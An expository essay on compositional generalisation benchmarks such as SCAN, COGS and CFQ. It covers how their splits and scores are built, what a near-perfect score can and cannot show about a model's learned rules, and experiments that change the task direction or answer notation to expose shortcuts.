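# What High Scores on Compositional Generalisation Benchmarks Show, and How to Check Them

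## Compositional splits and the claim that a high score supports

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Anyone who knows what "twice" means and has just learned the invented verb "dax" can carry out the order "dax twice" on first hearing it. Machine learning researchers test neural networks for this ability with compositional splits, which divide a set of examples so that the test items combine parts from the training data in ways that never appear there. A network that passes cannot have memorised the answers, since the test items were absent from training, but it is much less clear how it produced them.

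### The principle of compositionality

The tests are based on an idea from the philosophy of language, that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the whole expression means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes this version of the idea as its reference point. Philosophers often call it Frege's principle, after the logician Gottlob Frege, although he never stated it explicitly. Russin, Williams and colleagues, in *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), credit the first explicit statement to Rudolf Carnap, a former student of Frege's.

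The logician Richard Montague suggested a mathematical form for the principle in 1970. Let m be the function that gives each expression its meaning, and let F be a rule of syntax that joins expressions e₁ to eₖ into a larger one. The function m is compositional if every such F has a partner G, an operation on meanings, for which

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

One can join the words and then take the meaning of the whole, or take the meanings of the words and then combine those, and the result is the same. Mathematicians call a structure-preserving mapping of this kind a homomorphism. For the command "jump twice", F attaches "twice" to a verb and G writes an action sequence two times over:

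m(jump twice) = G(m(jump)) = G(JUMP) = JUMP JUMP.

The equation requires less than it seems to. Any function from meanings to meanings can serve as G, including one that doubles JUMP and does something unrelated to WALK. The equation also doesn't specify what counts as a part. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, point out that the principle is formally empty without a theory of syntax and a theory of meaning, because a "language" that treats every sentence as one indivisible part with its own meaning satisfies it. They add that the principle describes languages and doesn't specify what would make a speaker or a model compositional. Testing a model therefore requires choosing a grammar, a set of meanings, and a criterion for what behaviour counts as composing.

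### SCAN

The grammar and meanings of an artificial language are easy to supply, because its designer stipulates them. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, an artificial language of navigation commands. Its 13 words yield 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation into a sequence drawn from six actions. Four verbs ("walk", "look", "run" and "jump") are primitives, words whose meaning the language gives directly. Among the remaining words, "left" puts a left turn before an action, "opposite left" puts two, and "around left" makes the agent turn left and act four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a command's actions, and "and" and "after" link two commands.

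Take "jump opposite left after walk twice". The rule for "after" reverses the order of the two commands it joins:

m(x after y) = m(y) m(x).

So "walk twice" comes first, and the rule m(x twice) = m(x) m(x) turns it into WALK WALK. The other half, "jump opposite left", follows the rule m(u opposite left) = m(turn opposite left) m(u). Since "turn opposite left" means LTURN LTURN, this half becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. The full answer is WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. No rule mentions this command, and a learner who had worked out the few rules involved would not need an example of it.

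Four ways of dividing the commands matter for what follows.

The random split puts 80% of the commands in the training set and the rest in the test set. Every test command is new as a whole, but its parts appear often in training. For example, both halves of "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" occur in many training commands, joined to other phrases.

In the jump split, the training set contains every command without "jump", plus "jump" by itself. The test set contains all the longer commands that include "jump". Lake and Baroni repeated the lone "jump" until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so that too little exposure to the word could not explain failure.

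Baroni raised an objection to this design in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019). A learner that has only seen "jump" alone could reasonably conclude that "jump" does not combine with other words. The around-right split, from Loula, Baroni and Lake's *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), avoids this problem. Training includes "right" in other constructions and "around left" with every verb, but never a verb followed by "around right". Every word in the 4,476 test commands is thoroughly familiar from training. To interpret the commands, the learner has to use the symmetry between "left" and "right", which holds throughout the language.

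The length split trains on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tests on the 3,920 that need between 24 and 48.

### COGS

SCAN covers a sliver of English, and its outputs are action sequences where a linguist would want meanings. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to natural language. A model receives an English sentence and must produce its logical form, a formula that states who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake" the expected output is

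`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)`

The numbers are word positions counted from zero, and the asterisk marks a noun that follows "the". The agent is the eater and the theme is the thing eaten. The grammar used to generate the data covers sentence types that account for 70–80% of the sentences in five English corpora. Kim and Linzen made 24,155 training examples and a separate generalisation set of 21 cases with 1,000 sentences each.

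Most of the cases call for lexical generalisation, which means handling a known word in a position where training never put it. In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject. The test then includes sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where the correct formula has to list the hedgehog as the theme:

`*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2,x1) AND like.theme(x2,x4)`

The training set already contains many other nouns in object position, so the sentence pattern is not new. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) therefore describes lexical generalisation in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates.

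Structural generalisation, by contrast, tests sentence structures that are absent from training. In training, phrases like "on the plate" attach only to objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test includes "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase attaches to the subject. The model has to identify the cake as the thing that burned, even though "table" is the noun next to the verb. Two further cases nest phrases or clauses up to depth 12, while training stops at depth 2.

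Only these three of the 21 cases are structural. Since all cases have the same number of sentences, a model that got every lexical item right and every structural item wrong would score 18/21, or about 86%. An overall COGS score below 86% is therefore possible without any structural generalisation.

### CFQ

In SCAN and COGS, a designer picks which combinations to withhold. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), wanted a way to compute how compositional a split is. For their Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) dataset, they generated 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them, and paired each with a query in the database language SPARQL that would retrieve the answer from the Freebase knowledge base.

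Because rules generate every question, the program can record which rules it used. The single rules are the atoms, and the ways they combine are the compounds. Roughly, "directed", "Inception" and the pattern "Who [predicate] [entity]" are atoms, while "Who directed [entity]?" is a compound. On this approach, a good split keeps the atoms about equally frequent in training and test and makes the compounds differ as much as possible between the two. For example, one might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and test on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?".

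To put a number on "different", Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient. Write pₖ for the share that item k has in the training set and qₖ for its share in the test set. Then

C(α) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α).

The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Divergence is the distance from 1:

atom divergence = 1 − C(0.5), computed over atoms;

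compound divergence = 1 − C(0.1), computed over compounds, with weights that stop overlapping compounds from counting twice.

Because α is small in the compound formula, the compound divergence depends heavily on whether a compound occurs in training at all, and much less on how often. Suppose the test set contains only two compounds, one with a 90% share and one with 10%. If training contains only the rarer one, the compound divergence is 0.87. If the common one makes up a tenth of the training data, the divergence drops to 0.15. With α at 0.5, the same change would lower it only from 0.68 to 0.40.

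For CFQ, Keysers and colleagues prefer splits with the highest compound divergence their search can find (about 0.7) while atom divergence stays at or below 0.02. They call these maximum-compound-divergence splits and built the same kind for SCAN. Researchers disagree about whether compound divergence is what makes these splits hard, a question covered in the section on training data.

### What goes into a score

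The usual scoring rule is exact match, which counts an output as right only if all of it equals the expected output. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) still used it for SCAN, COGS and CFQ. The rule is severe because it gives no credit for nearly correct outputs. One network that Loula and colleagues trained answered "walk around right" with a single left turn among the four right turns, which scores zero under exact match, just as a completely wrong answer would. Exact match also makes the score depend on notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) objects that COGS aims to assess whether models can compute meanings but tests whether they can predict formulas in one specific format.

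Scores also depend partly on chance. In Kim and Linzen's experiments, a random seed determined the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. They ran each network five times with different seeds. Scores on the ordinary test hardly differed between runs, but on the generalisation set the standard deviation was 6 to 8 percentage points for networks with the same design and training data. A single run, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about a type of network, and it helps to know how many runs a published score is based on.

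Kim and Linzen trained their networks from scratch, only on COGS, so they could tell exactly which combinations were new to each network. A pretrained model has already learned from a large body of text, typically by predicting the next word. It may have processed many sentences with "hedgehog" as the object of a verb before its first COGS sentence. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues conclude in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) that strong claims about generalisation may have to be limited to custom-trained models, since researchers cannot tell what large pretrained ones have been exposed to.

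### The early scores

The table compares the first scores on compositional splits with scores on an easier division of the same data. All the networks learned from scratch. Most were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and the rest were Transformers, which relate all the words of the input to one another at once. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates that control how much it retains.

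| Benchmark | Easier division | Compositional split | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, jump | 99.8% (random split) | 1.2% | best LSTM on each split |
| SCAN, length | 99.8% (random split) | 20.8% | best recurrent network on each split |
| SCAN, around right | 98.4% (only "jump around right" withheld) | 2.5% | one LSTM design |
| COGS | 96–99% (ordinary test) | 16–35% | two LSTMs, one Transformer |
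| CFQ | 97.4–98.5% (random split) | 14.9–18.9% | one LSTM, two Transformers |

Later papers often quote scores of 99.8% on the random split and 1.2% on the jump split. These come from two different LSTM set-ups, each the best of many on its own split. The design that did best overall scored 99.7% on the random split and 0.08% on jump, so the large gap remains when the same design is used for both.

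Lake and Baroni repeated the jump experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command, and the design that had scored 0.08% now scored 90.0%. They explain that the action LTURN appears throughout the training outputs, in the answers to commands like "walk left", while JUMP appears only as the answer to "jump". Both versions require the same rules of composition, so the large gap in scores came from how much the model could learn about one output symbol from the training data.

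Later methods came close to 100% on the jump split. Russin and colleagues describe one that uses a neural network to infer an explicit grammar from a few examples. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) lists many more, but warns that they need either extra training data or drastic changes to the architecture. Ordinary Transformers also came close to 100% once researchers added more verbs to SCAN, according to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026). Models are therefore no longer limited to the low scores of 2017 to 2020, and the open question is how to interpret the high scores.

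### Three claims

The claim that a high score shows "genuine compositional understanding" can mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence. Later sections examine which of them a near-perfect score supports.

The claim may be about behaviour, that the model gives the correct output for every expression the rules allow. This already goes beyond the score, which covers only the expressions in the test. The gap is small for SCAN, because its language is finite and one could in principle check all 20,910 commands. The grammar of COGS allows unlimited nesting, so any test set covers only a sample of its expressions.

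The claim may instead be about procedure, that something inside the model represents the parts and combines them. Correct behaviour does not guarantee this. Russin and colleagues retell the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 possible sentences. One speaker might know the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences. Both would behave the same way on those sentences. Evans thought we could still tell which kind of speaker we had by examining the speaker's internal states, or by introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker understands it in others. The second method is essentially the jump split.

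Researchers disagree about how much that method can show. Russin and colleagues hold that behaviour can settle whether a network reproduces the signs of compositionality, and that examining its internals bears on a further question, whether the network merely implements a classical system of rules. Vegner and colleagues give the internals more weight. They note that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, whose 1988 critique of neural networks shaped this debate, argued about the structure of mental representations, whereas the benchmarks measure behaviour. A behavioural test would bear on representations only if composition were the only way to pass it, and they think this is very difficult to demonstrate.

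Finally, the claim may be about acquisition, meaning that the model learned the rules from the data rather than receiving them from its designer. Hupkes and colleagues make this distinction between models that are "compositional by design", such as networks that follow a ready-made parse tree, and models that have to learn to compose. The difference is easy to miss when only the score is reported. A short program that copied out SCAN's published rules would compose parts in the plainest sense and score 100% on every split without learning anything from the data.

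MIRAGE, the model in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), averaged 99.59% on SCAN, with near-perfect scores on every split. It was trained on randomly generated grammars and no SCAN examples, so it did learn a general skill at applying rules. But it can handle a new grammar only when it is given that grammar's specification. Its score is good evidence that it can apply SCAN's rules, but no evidence that it could have discovered them from commands and actions, which the jump split was originally designed to test.

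## What a test score can establish in principle

MIRAGE already had SCAN's rules. A perfect score on the jump split would be more informative if it came from a network that had learned from example commands. That case is useful for working out what a perfect score can establish, because the split covers every SCAN command that contains "jump".

SCAN's grammar has no recursion, so one can count its commands. There are 102 commands without "and" or "after", and either word can join any two of them:

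102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910.

The same count without the verb "jump" gives 81 + 2 × 81² = 13,203 commands. The remaining 7,707 commands contain "jump", and Lake and Baroni test on 7,706 of them, leaving out only the command "jump" by itself.

Most test sets are samples, so a model that gets all 1,000 sentences of a COGS case right could still fail on up to 0.37% of further sentences of the same kind, by the usual 95% confidence interval. SCAN's jump split leaves no further jump commands to test, so a perfect score on it has no such margin of error.

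A SCAN score doesn't establish what a model would do with any input beyond those commands. A function that follows SCAN's rules everywhere and one that follows them only for the 20,910 commands, answering WALK to anything else, would both get full marks on every possible split of SCAN. They would differ on "dax twice", even after someone supplies the meaning of "dax", and on "jump and walk and run", since SCAN never joins more than two commands. They would also differ on a request to write the actions in another notation.

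The same evidence can fit two descriptions that lead to different predictions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with emeralds, and Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies it to AI tests. Every emerald examined so far is green. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. If all emeralds are green, the next one first examined after that date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Similarly, a high score on a set of legal questions could mean that a model can reason about law, or that it recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources. Reynolds adds that more questions generated in the same narrow way may not distinguish between the two. For example, adding a verb "hop" to SCAN and holding it out the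 way "jump" was would produce thousands of new test items, but a shortcut that works for "jump" would probably work for "hop" too.

Ordinary training produces models that score equally well on one test but behave differently on others, without anyone designing them to. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models that did equally well on ordinary held-out data, then ran stress tests on them, which probe specific aspects of behaviour. Models that differed only in their random seed performed differently on these tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Compositional splits are harder than ordinary held-out data, but *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model can also do well by accident on tests whose data differ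 from the training data.

### How easily a shortcut could earn the score

Finite evidence can support a general claim without proving it, which is why people are right to expect the next emerald to be green. A high score is stronger evidence that a model uses the rules when a model with a shortcut would be less likely to get the same score. According to Hupkes and colleagues, work with artificial data sets typically assumes that only a model that learned to interpret the data compositionally can find the right answers. This assumption implies that a model with a shortcut has almost no chance of getting a high score.

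Bayes' rule shows what happens when the chance is larger. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model either uses the rules or uses a shortcut. Then

P(rules | score) = P(score | rules) · P(rules) / [P(score | rules) · P(rules) + P(score | shortcut) · P(shortcut)].

The following numbers are invented. Before the test, we give the rules a probability of 0.3. A model that uses them would get a near-perfect score with probability 0.95, and a model with a shortcut would do so with probability 0.6. After a near-perfect score,

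P(rules | score) = (0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 0.40.

The score has moved us from 0.30 to 0.40, and a shortcut is still the better bet. Now add a test that a model with a shortcut passes only 5% of the time, while a model with the rules again passes 95% of the time. If the model passes,

P(rules | both) = (0.95 × 0.404) / (0.95 × 0.404 + 0.05 × 0.596) ≈ 0.93.

This calculation assumes that, given how the model works, the second result is independent of the first. More items from the old recipe would violate that assumption. A shortcut that passed once would pass again about as reliably as the rules would, so the probability would stay near 0.40 however many items we added.

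Low scores need the same care. If a model failed the second test, the probability that it uses rules would fall to about 0.03. But if the test required an awkward output format that made even rule-using models fail half the time, the probability would fall only to 0.26.

One way to test whether a shortcut could earn a given score is to build one. Bruns (2025) did something close to this in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*. The paper uses ReCOGS, which keeps the sentences of COGS but changes the notation of the logical forms. Bruns wrote a program by hand in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a Transformer can compute. The program tags each word with its possible parts of speech and compares the sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase". An extra rule makes it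 skip any noun that follows a preposition when it looks for the agent or theme, so in "The cake on the table burned" it skips "table" and finds "cake".

The program never builds a tree and has no recursive rules. It still scored 100% on the ordinary test, 100% on the two cases with deeper nesting and 99.59% on the other 19 generalisation cases together. Its one weak case, at 92.2%, moves phrases like "on the table" from object to subject. Bruns concludes that success on ReCOGS, and by extension on COGS, does not require a tree-structured representation.

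Whether this program counts as a shortcut depends on the claim being tested. Bruns regards it as systematic and compositional, and it does combine familiar parts by general rules. But it is a clear counterexample to the claim that a high-scoring model must be applying the recursive grammar. It doesn't settle the probability in Bayes' rule, because a person wrote it, and it doesn't show how often training would produce something similar. There is more direct evidence for SCAN, since some very simple decoders score 100% on it, as the next section describes.

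### Wei's argument from computational complexity

Wei (2026) takes a much stricter view in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, arguing that no benchmark score, however high, can be evidence that a model learned the compositional rule.

Wei defines structural generalisation using a finite set of meanings and a finite set of operations that combine them. An expression is either a single meaning or an operation applied to smaller expressions. A system has structural generalisation if it evaluates every such expression correctly, at any depth. Wei argues that benchmark designers already work in the spirit of this definition. SLOG, a 2023 benchmark for structural generalisation, nests phrases up to 12 deep, although people rarely go beyond five, because its designers wanted to test knowledge of the grammar rather than human memory limits, and the grammar has no maximum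 depth.

A compiler with the grammar of COGS written into it would meet this definition without a single training example, as would the program that copies out SCAN's rules. Wei therefore distinguishes having the ability from having learned it, and objects that benchmark scores conflate the two. On SLOG, a system called AM-Parser scored 70.8% and a plain Transformer 40.6%. In AM-Parser, a neural network predicts which words combine and by which operation, and a hand-designed algebra then works out the meaning. In Montague's equation, the network has to learn the F side (the syntax) but is given the G side (the operations on meanings), while the Transformer has to learn both. Wei compares this to ranking a student who already has half the answers against one taking a closed-book exam.

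This part of the argument is sound and needs no complexity theory. The remedy is also simple, because anyone can read a system's description to see what its designers built in. The rest of the argument is more ambitious and weaker.

It concerns two classes of problem. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, using gates that can count their active inputs. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits with simpler gates can solve when the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Both classes limit the circuit to a reasonable size. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Complexity theorists generally believe that some problems in NC¹ are outside TC⁰, but Wei, writing in July 2026, has to assume this without proof.

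The argument then has three steps:

1. Working out whether a nested formula of "and", "or" and "not" is true is among the hardest problems in NC¹, as Samuel Buss proved in 1987. English can express such formulas, for example "both true and it is not the case that false". Evaluating the meaning of English sentences is therefore at least that hard.
2. A Transformer that answers directly can only solve problems in TC⁰. One that first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, can in principle compute anything a computer can. However, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, prove that under certain conditions the problems it can learn in a way that carries over to longer inputs still lie within TC⁰.
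3. If NC¹ really is larger than TC⁰, a Transformer cannot learn to evaluate sentences of every depth. Whatever it learns must go wrong on infinitely many of them.

Wei calls the function the Transformer does learn a "mirage" (unrelated to the MIRAGE model) because it can match the true rule on any finite range. TC⁰ includes every finite lookup table, so for any finite test, TC⁰ contains a function that passes it.

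The second step depends heavily on its conditions. Kraus and colleagues assume a fixed stock of symbols, standard ways of encoding word position, and an idealised learner that fits all its training data perfectly and prefers simple solutions. They prove that learning fails for some relation between training length and test length, but the failure might appear only on inputs vastly longer than those in training. They also show that a Transformer with the right chain-of-thought format can learn to simulate any computer program if the stock of symbols may grow with the input, so that each position gets its own label. In their experiments, small Transformers trained on sequences of up to 30 symbols generalised better to longer ones when given such labels.

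Wei replies that an unlimited stock of symbols does not fit the definition's requirement of "finite means". That objection is fair for an ideal speaker of an infinite language. But every actual Transformer has a maximum input length, and Kraus and colleagues point out that a number of labels equal to half that length would be enough. The limit on learning therefore applies to an idealisation and cannot be used to predict where a particular model will fail.

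The link to the benchmarks is even weaker. SCAN is finite, so the theorem does not apply to it. COGS and SLOG use grammars with unlimited nesting, but their tasks differ from the one in Buss's proof because a model has to write a logical form without working out whether it is true. Wei leaves open which of their test cases are hard in the NC¹ sense. Bruns's flat program handled both COGS cases with deeper nesting, which suggests that those two are not hard in this sense, at least at the depths tested.

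A high score can still be evidence, even though a lookup table could pass the test. That possibility shows only that P(score | shortcut) is above zero, not that it is high. The table would need correct entries for thousands of commands that were not in the network's training data, and training would have to produce those entries somehow. Wei is right that no finite score can prove correctness at every depth, but the same is true of any general claim that rests on finite evidence.

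### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem in testing traits like personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of AI benchmarks. Their 29 reviewers went through 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six major conferences between 2018 and 2024.

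| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested (of those with a definition) | 47.8% |
| Scoring uses exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Paper compares the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

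These figures are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covered language-model benchmarks of all kinds, so compositional splits may do better or worse than average.

Still, several of Bean and colleagues' recommendations fit compositional benchmarks closely. They advise researchers to measure the components of an ability separately. On COGS, for example, a model can fail the structural cases completely without this being apparent from its overall score. They also advise testing separately for skills that a benchmark requires but is not meant to measure, such as producing a particular output format. A valid test should also agree with other tests of the same ability. Researchers have checked this for compositional benchmarks by correlating the same models' scores on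 different benchmarks.

From the claim that a model generalises on SCAN, people usually go on to conclude that it has learned to compose, that a product containing it will therefore understand unfamiliar instructions, and that the product is safe to rely on. Reynolds argues that the final conclusion can be false even if there is good evidence for every step. In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. Both findings are correct, but they don't establish that the final memos are reliable, because neither study measured how often the application misses relevant cases. If it overlooks a decisive case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of the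 memos are seriously wrong.

To find gaps like this, Reynolds compares each study with the next on five points: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. A SCAN score and a claim about a household robot differ on nearly all of them. The score may come from a small network that was trained only on SCAN, was tested on commands drawn from a 13-word vocabulary, and got credit only for producing the exact sequence of actions. The robot would run a different model, and its owner could ask for anything, in any words. Testing the robot on a sample of its owner's requests would give better evidence for the claim and make the SCAN score unnecessary for supporting it.

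### Whether correct behaviour could be enough

All of this assumes that using the rules involves more than getting the answers right. A behaviourist would disagree, and say that a model understands if it responds correctly across a broad enough range of situations, because that is all "understanding" means. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), set out the strongest version of this position before attacking it. He quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would have as good a claim as any human to know what the words mean, whatever its internal mechanism.

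The behaviourist view has some merit. If we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be prejudice to call them unintelligent because their brains worked differently, as Block agrees. The behaviourist can also rule out the function that answers WALK outside SCAN. Block's version of the view requires the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say, including things nobody actually asks, and the WALK function would fail if someone tried "dax twice". A behaviourist therefore sees a shortcut only as behaviour that goes wrong on some input, and would fix a misleading test by making it broader.

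Block objects by describing a machine that would respond sensibly to anything for an hour. Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing, and Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every one in which the machine's side makes sense. The machine looks up the conversation so far, picks a listed one that begins the same way and types its next line. The team could do the same for conversations of any other fixed length. Yet according to Block the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

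Block does not think this applies to every machine that people program. He argues that if designers give a machine general means of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, much as a child's intelligence is its own even though the parents had a hand in it. The lookup machine only passes on answers. Wei's distinction between "given" and "learned" is similar but stricter. A compiler with hand-written rules works out its answers, but Wei still denies that it has learned anything.

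Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that most philosophers side with Block, but the wider dispute continues. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes people who think that language models have passed this test and who infer that the models think. Others agree that the models have passed but reject the inference.

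Nobody could build Block's machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a lookup table for 100-word conversations, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. *Understanding AI* (2024) cites a result by Drew McDermott that such a machine is at most logically possible, because the laws of nature rule it out. This doesn't refute Block, because he was asking what intelligence means, and an imaginary case is enough for that. But it does help the behaviourist with real systems, because a real system that behaves correctly over a vast range cannot be doing so by lookup. If the range is infinite, as in Wei's definition, no finite table could cover it even in principle.

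The behaviourist cannot rule out a lookup table for SCAN because of its size, since a table of all 20,910 commands would fit in a small file. The evidence against a table comes from the jump split, because stored training examples cannot supply "jump twice". *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot supply 13 × 12. Millière and Buckner propose treating lookup as the default explanation of what a language model does until the evidence rules it out. The jump split can rule out the plainest form of lookup, but a shortcut can be more general than a table and still fall short of the rules. It might handle "jump twice" without having stored the answer and still fail on "jump and walk and run".

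## Experiments that change the task or the answer format

Researchers can look for a shortcut by changing the benchmark so that the shortcut stops working. They keep the rules a model has to learn and change one other property, such as the direction of translation or the notation of the answers. Then they train a new network of the same kind on the changed version, called a controlled variant, and compare the two scores. A new network is needed because one trained on only one notation cannot answer in another. If the score depended only on the rules, it would stay about the same. The method also works on low scores, since a network may fail for reasons unrelated to composition.

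### SCAN backwards

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues observed in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN never requires a network to look back at its own output. For "jump opposite left after walk twice", a network can start at "walk", write WALK twice, move to "jump opposite left", write two left turns and a jump, and stop. It has to keep its place in the command and count repetitions, but it doesn't need to consult the actions it has already written. The counting is limited because SCAN's grammar has no recursion. The longest single phrases, such as "jump around left thrice", produce 24 actions. A network could therefore solve SCAN by moving a pointer through the command and translating it piece by piece.

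To test this, Bastings and colleagues altered the decoder, the part of the network that writes the output one symbol at a time. At each step, an ordinary decoder receives the symbol it has just written, a summary of the relevant part of the command, and its internal state from the previous step. They removed the first of these inputs. The altered decoder can still count, because its internal state carries over, but it gets no information about which symbols it has written.

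They also needed a task on which the missing link would matter, so they reversed SCAN to make NACS, in which the network receives the actions and has to write a command that produces them. The words and rules are the same, but WALK RUN now has two right answers, "walk and run" and "run after walk", and the scoring accepts either. Every command with "and" has a partner with "after", so this kind of ambiguity affects 20,808 of the 20,910 commands. A decoder with no record of having started with "walk" can easily mix the two answers and continue with "after run", which is wrong because "walk after run" means RUN WALK.

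The table gives scores averaged over three training runs for a simple recurrent network and a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a relative of the LSTM. In the turn-left split, the training set contains "turn left" only by itself. For the last two rows, the training set contains "jump" by itself and in 32 longer commands.

| Split and direction | Simple, full | Simple, cut | GRU, full | GRU, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
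| Random, SCAN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random, NACS | 99.8% | 61.1% | 99.8% | 51.2% |
| Turn left, SCAN | 81.1% | 92.0% | 59.1% | 90.8% |
| Turn left, NACS | 44.1% | 18.6% | 55.9% | 16.9% |
| Jump with 32 extra, SCAN | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Jump with 32 extra, NACS | 69.1% | 15.9% | 42.0% | 10.9% |

On the random split, all four networks score perfectly on SCAN, even though two of them lack a link that most networks of this kind have. The effect of the missing link is immediately clear from their scores on NACS.

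The turn-left results are more striking, because there the cut networks beat the full ones on SCAN and then do worst on NACS. Bastings and colleagues had predicted the advantage on SCAN, reasoning that a decoder with access to its earlier outputs may pick up accidental patterns in the training answers, and that a weaker decoder is less likely to do so. The prediction failed for the LSTM, whose SCAN score fell from 83.8% to 57.6% when they cut the link. The cut networks' advantage on SCAN is also uncertain because some of the full networks' turn-left scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 17 points. That variation is far too small to explain the cut networks' collapse on NACS.

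The last two rows matter most for interpreting a near-perfect score. No network exceeded 12.5% on the standard jump split, but with 32 extra commands all of them reached at least 99.6% on SCAN. Even the full networks then scored only 69.1% and 42.0% on NACS. They had learned to translate "jump" in one direction from a few dozen examples but could not reliably use the same correspondence in reverse.

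Bastings and colleagues conclude that a perfect SCAN score does not imply strong generalisation, the human ability to work out the meaning of a new phrase from its parts. The cut networks show that a perfect score is possible without any means of making one part of an answer fit another. These networks arguably did compose, because finding each part, translating it and repeating it the right number of times is exactly what SCAN's rules prescribe. On that view, they do worse on NACS only because they lack a component. This is fair as far as SCAN goes, but people usually cite a SCAN score as evidence of a wider ability.

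Cutting the link mattered much less in real translation than on NACS. When Bastings and colleagues tested their GRUs without the link, the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, fell from 32.1 to 30.2 for English to French and from 37.5 to 35.9 for French to English.

### Symbols that carry no meaning

SCAN's answers are plain lists of actions, which leave little choice of notation, but the logical forms in COGS can be written in countless ways without changing their meaning. Transformers and LSTMs did so badly on COGS that Kim and Linzen thought the models they had tested were incapable of high accuracy. In *ReCOGS*, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts examined how much of this failure came from the notation. They changed details that don't affect a formula's meaning and used the same two types of network, training each version 20 times with different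 seeds.

The smallest change was to delete redundant symbols. In COGS, a variable such as `x_1` consists of three symbols: an "x", an underscore and a number. The "x" and the underscore are always the same, so the number is enough to identify the variable. For "James rolled Paula", deleting them changes `roll.theme(x_1, Paula)` in the formula to `roll.theme(1, Paula)`.

This sentence belongs to one of the harder lexical cases, in which the name "Paula" appears in training only as a one-word example. Deleting the two symbols raised the Transformer's score on this case from 62.4% to 81.1%. The score rose from 74.4% to 91.9% on names that appeared only as subjects in training but as objects in the test.

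Wu and colleagues suggest that the prefix matters because "x" follows a comma so often in the training formulas. It does so 44,846 times, compared with 4,279 times for "Emma", the most common name. A network that has just written a comma is therefore strongly biased towards writing "x", even where a name belongs. Without the prefix, many different numbers follow commas, and no single symbol dominates.

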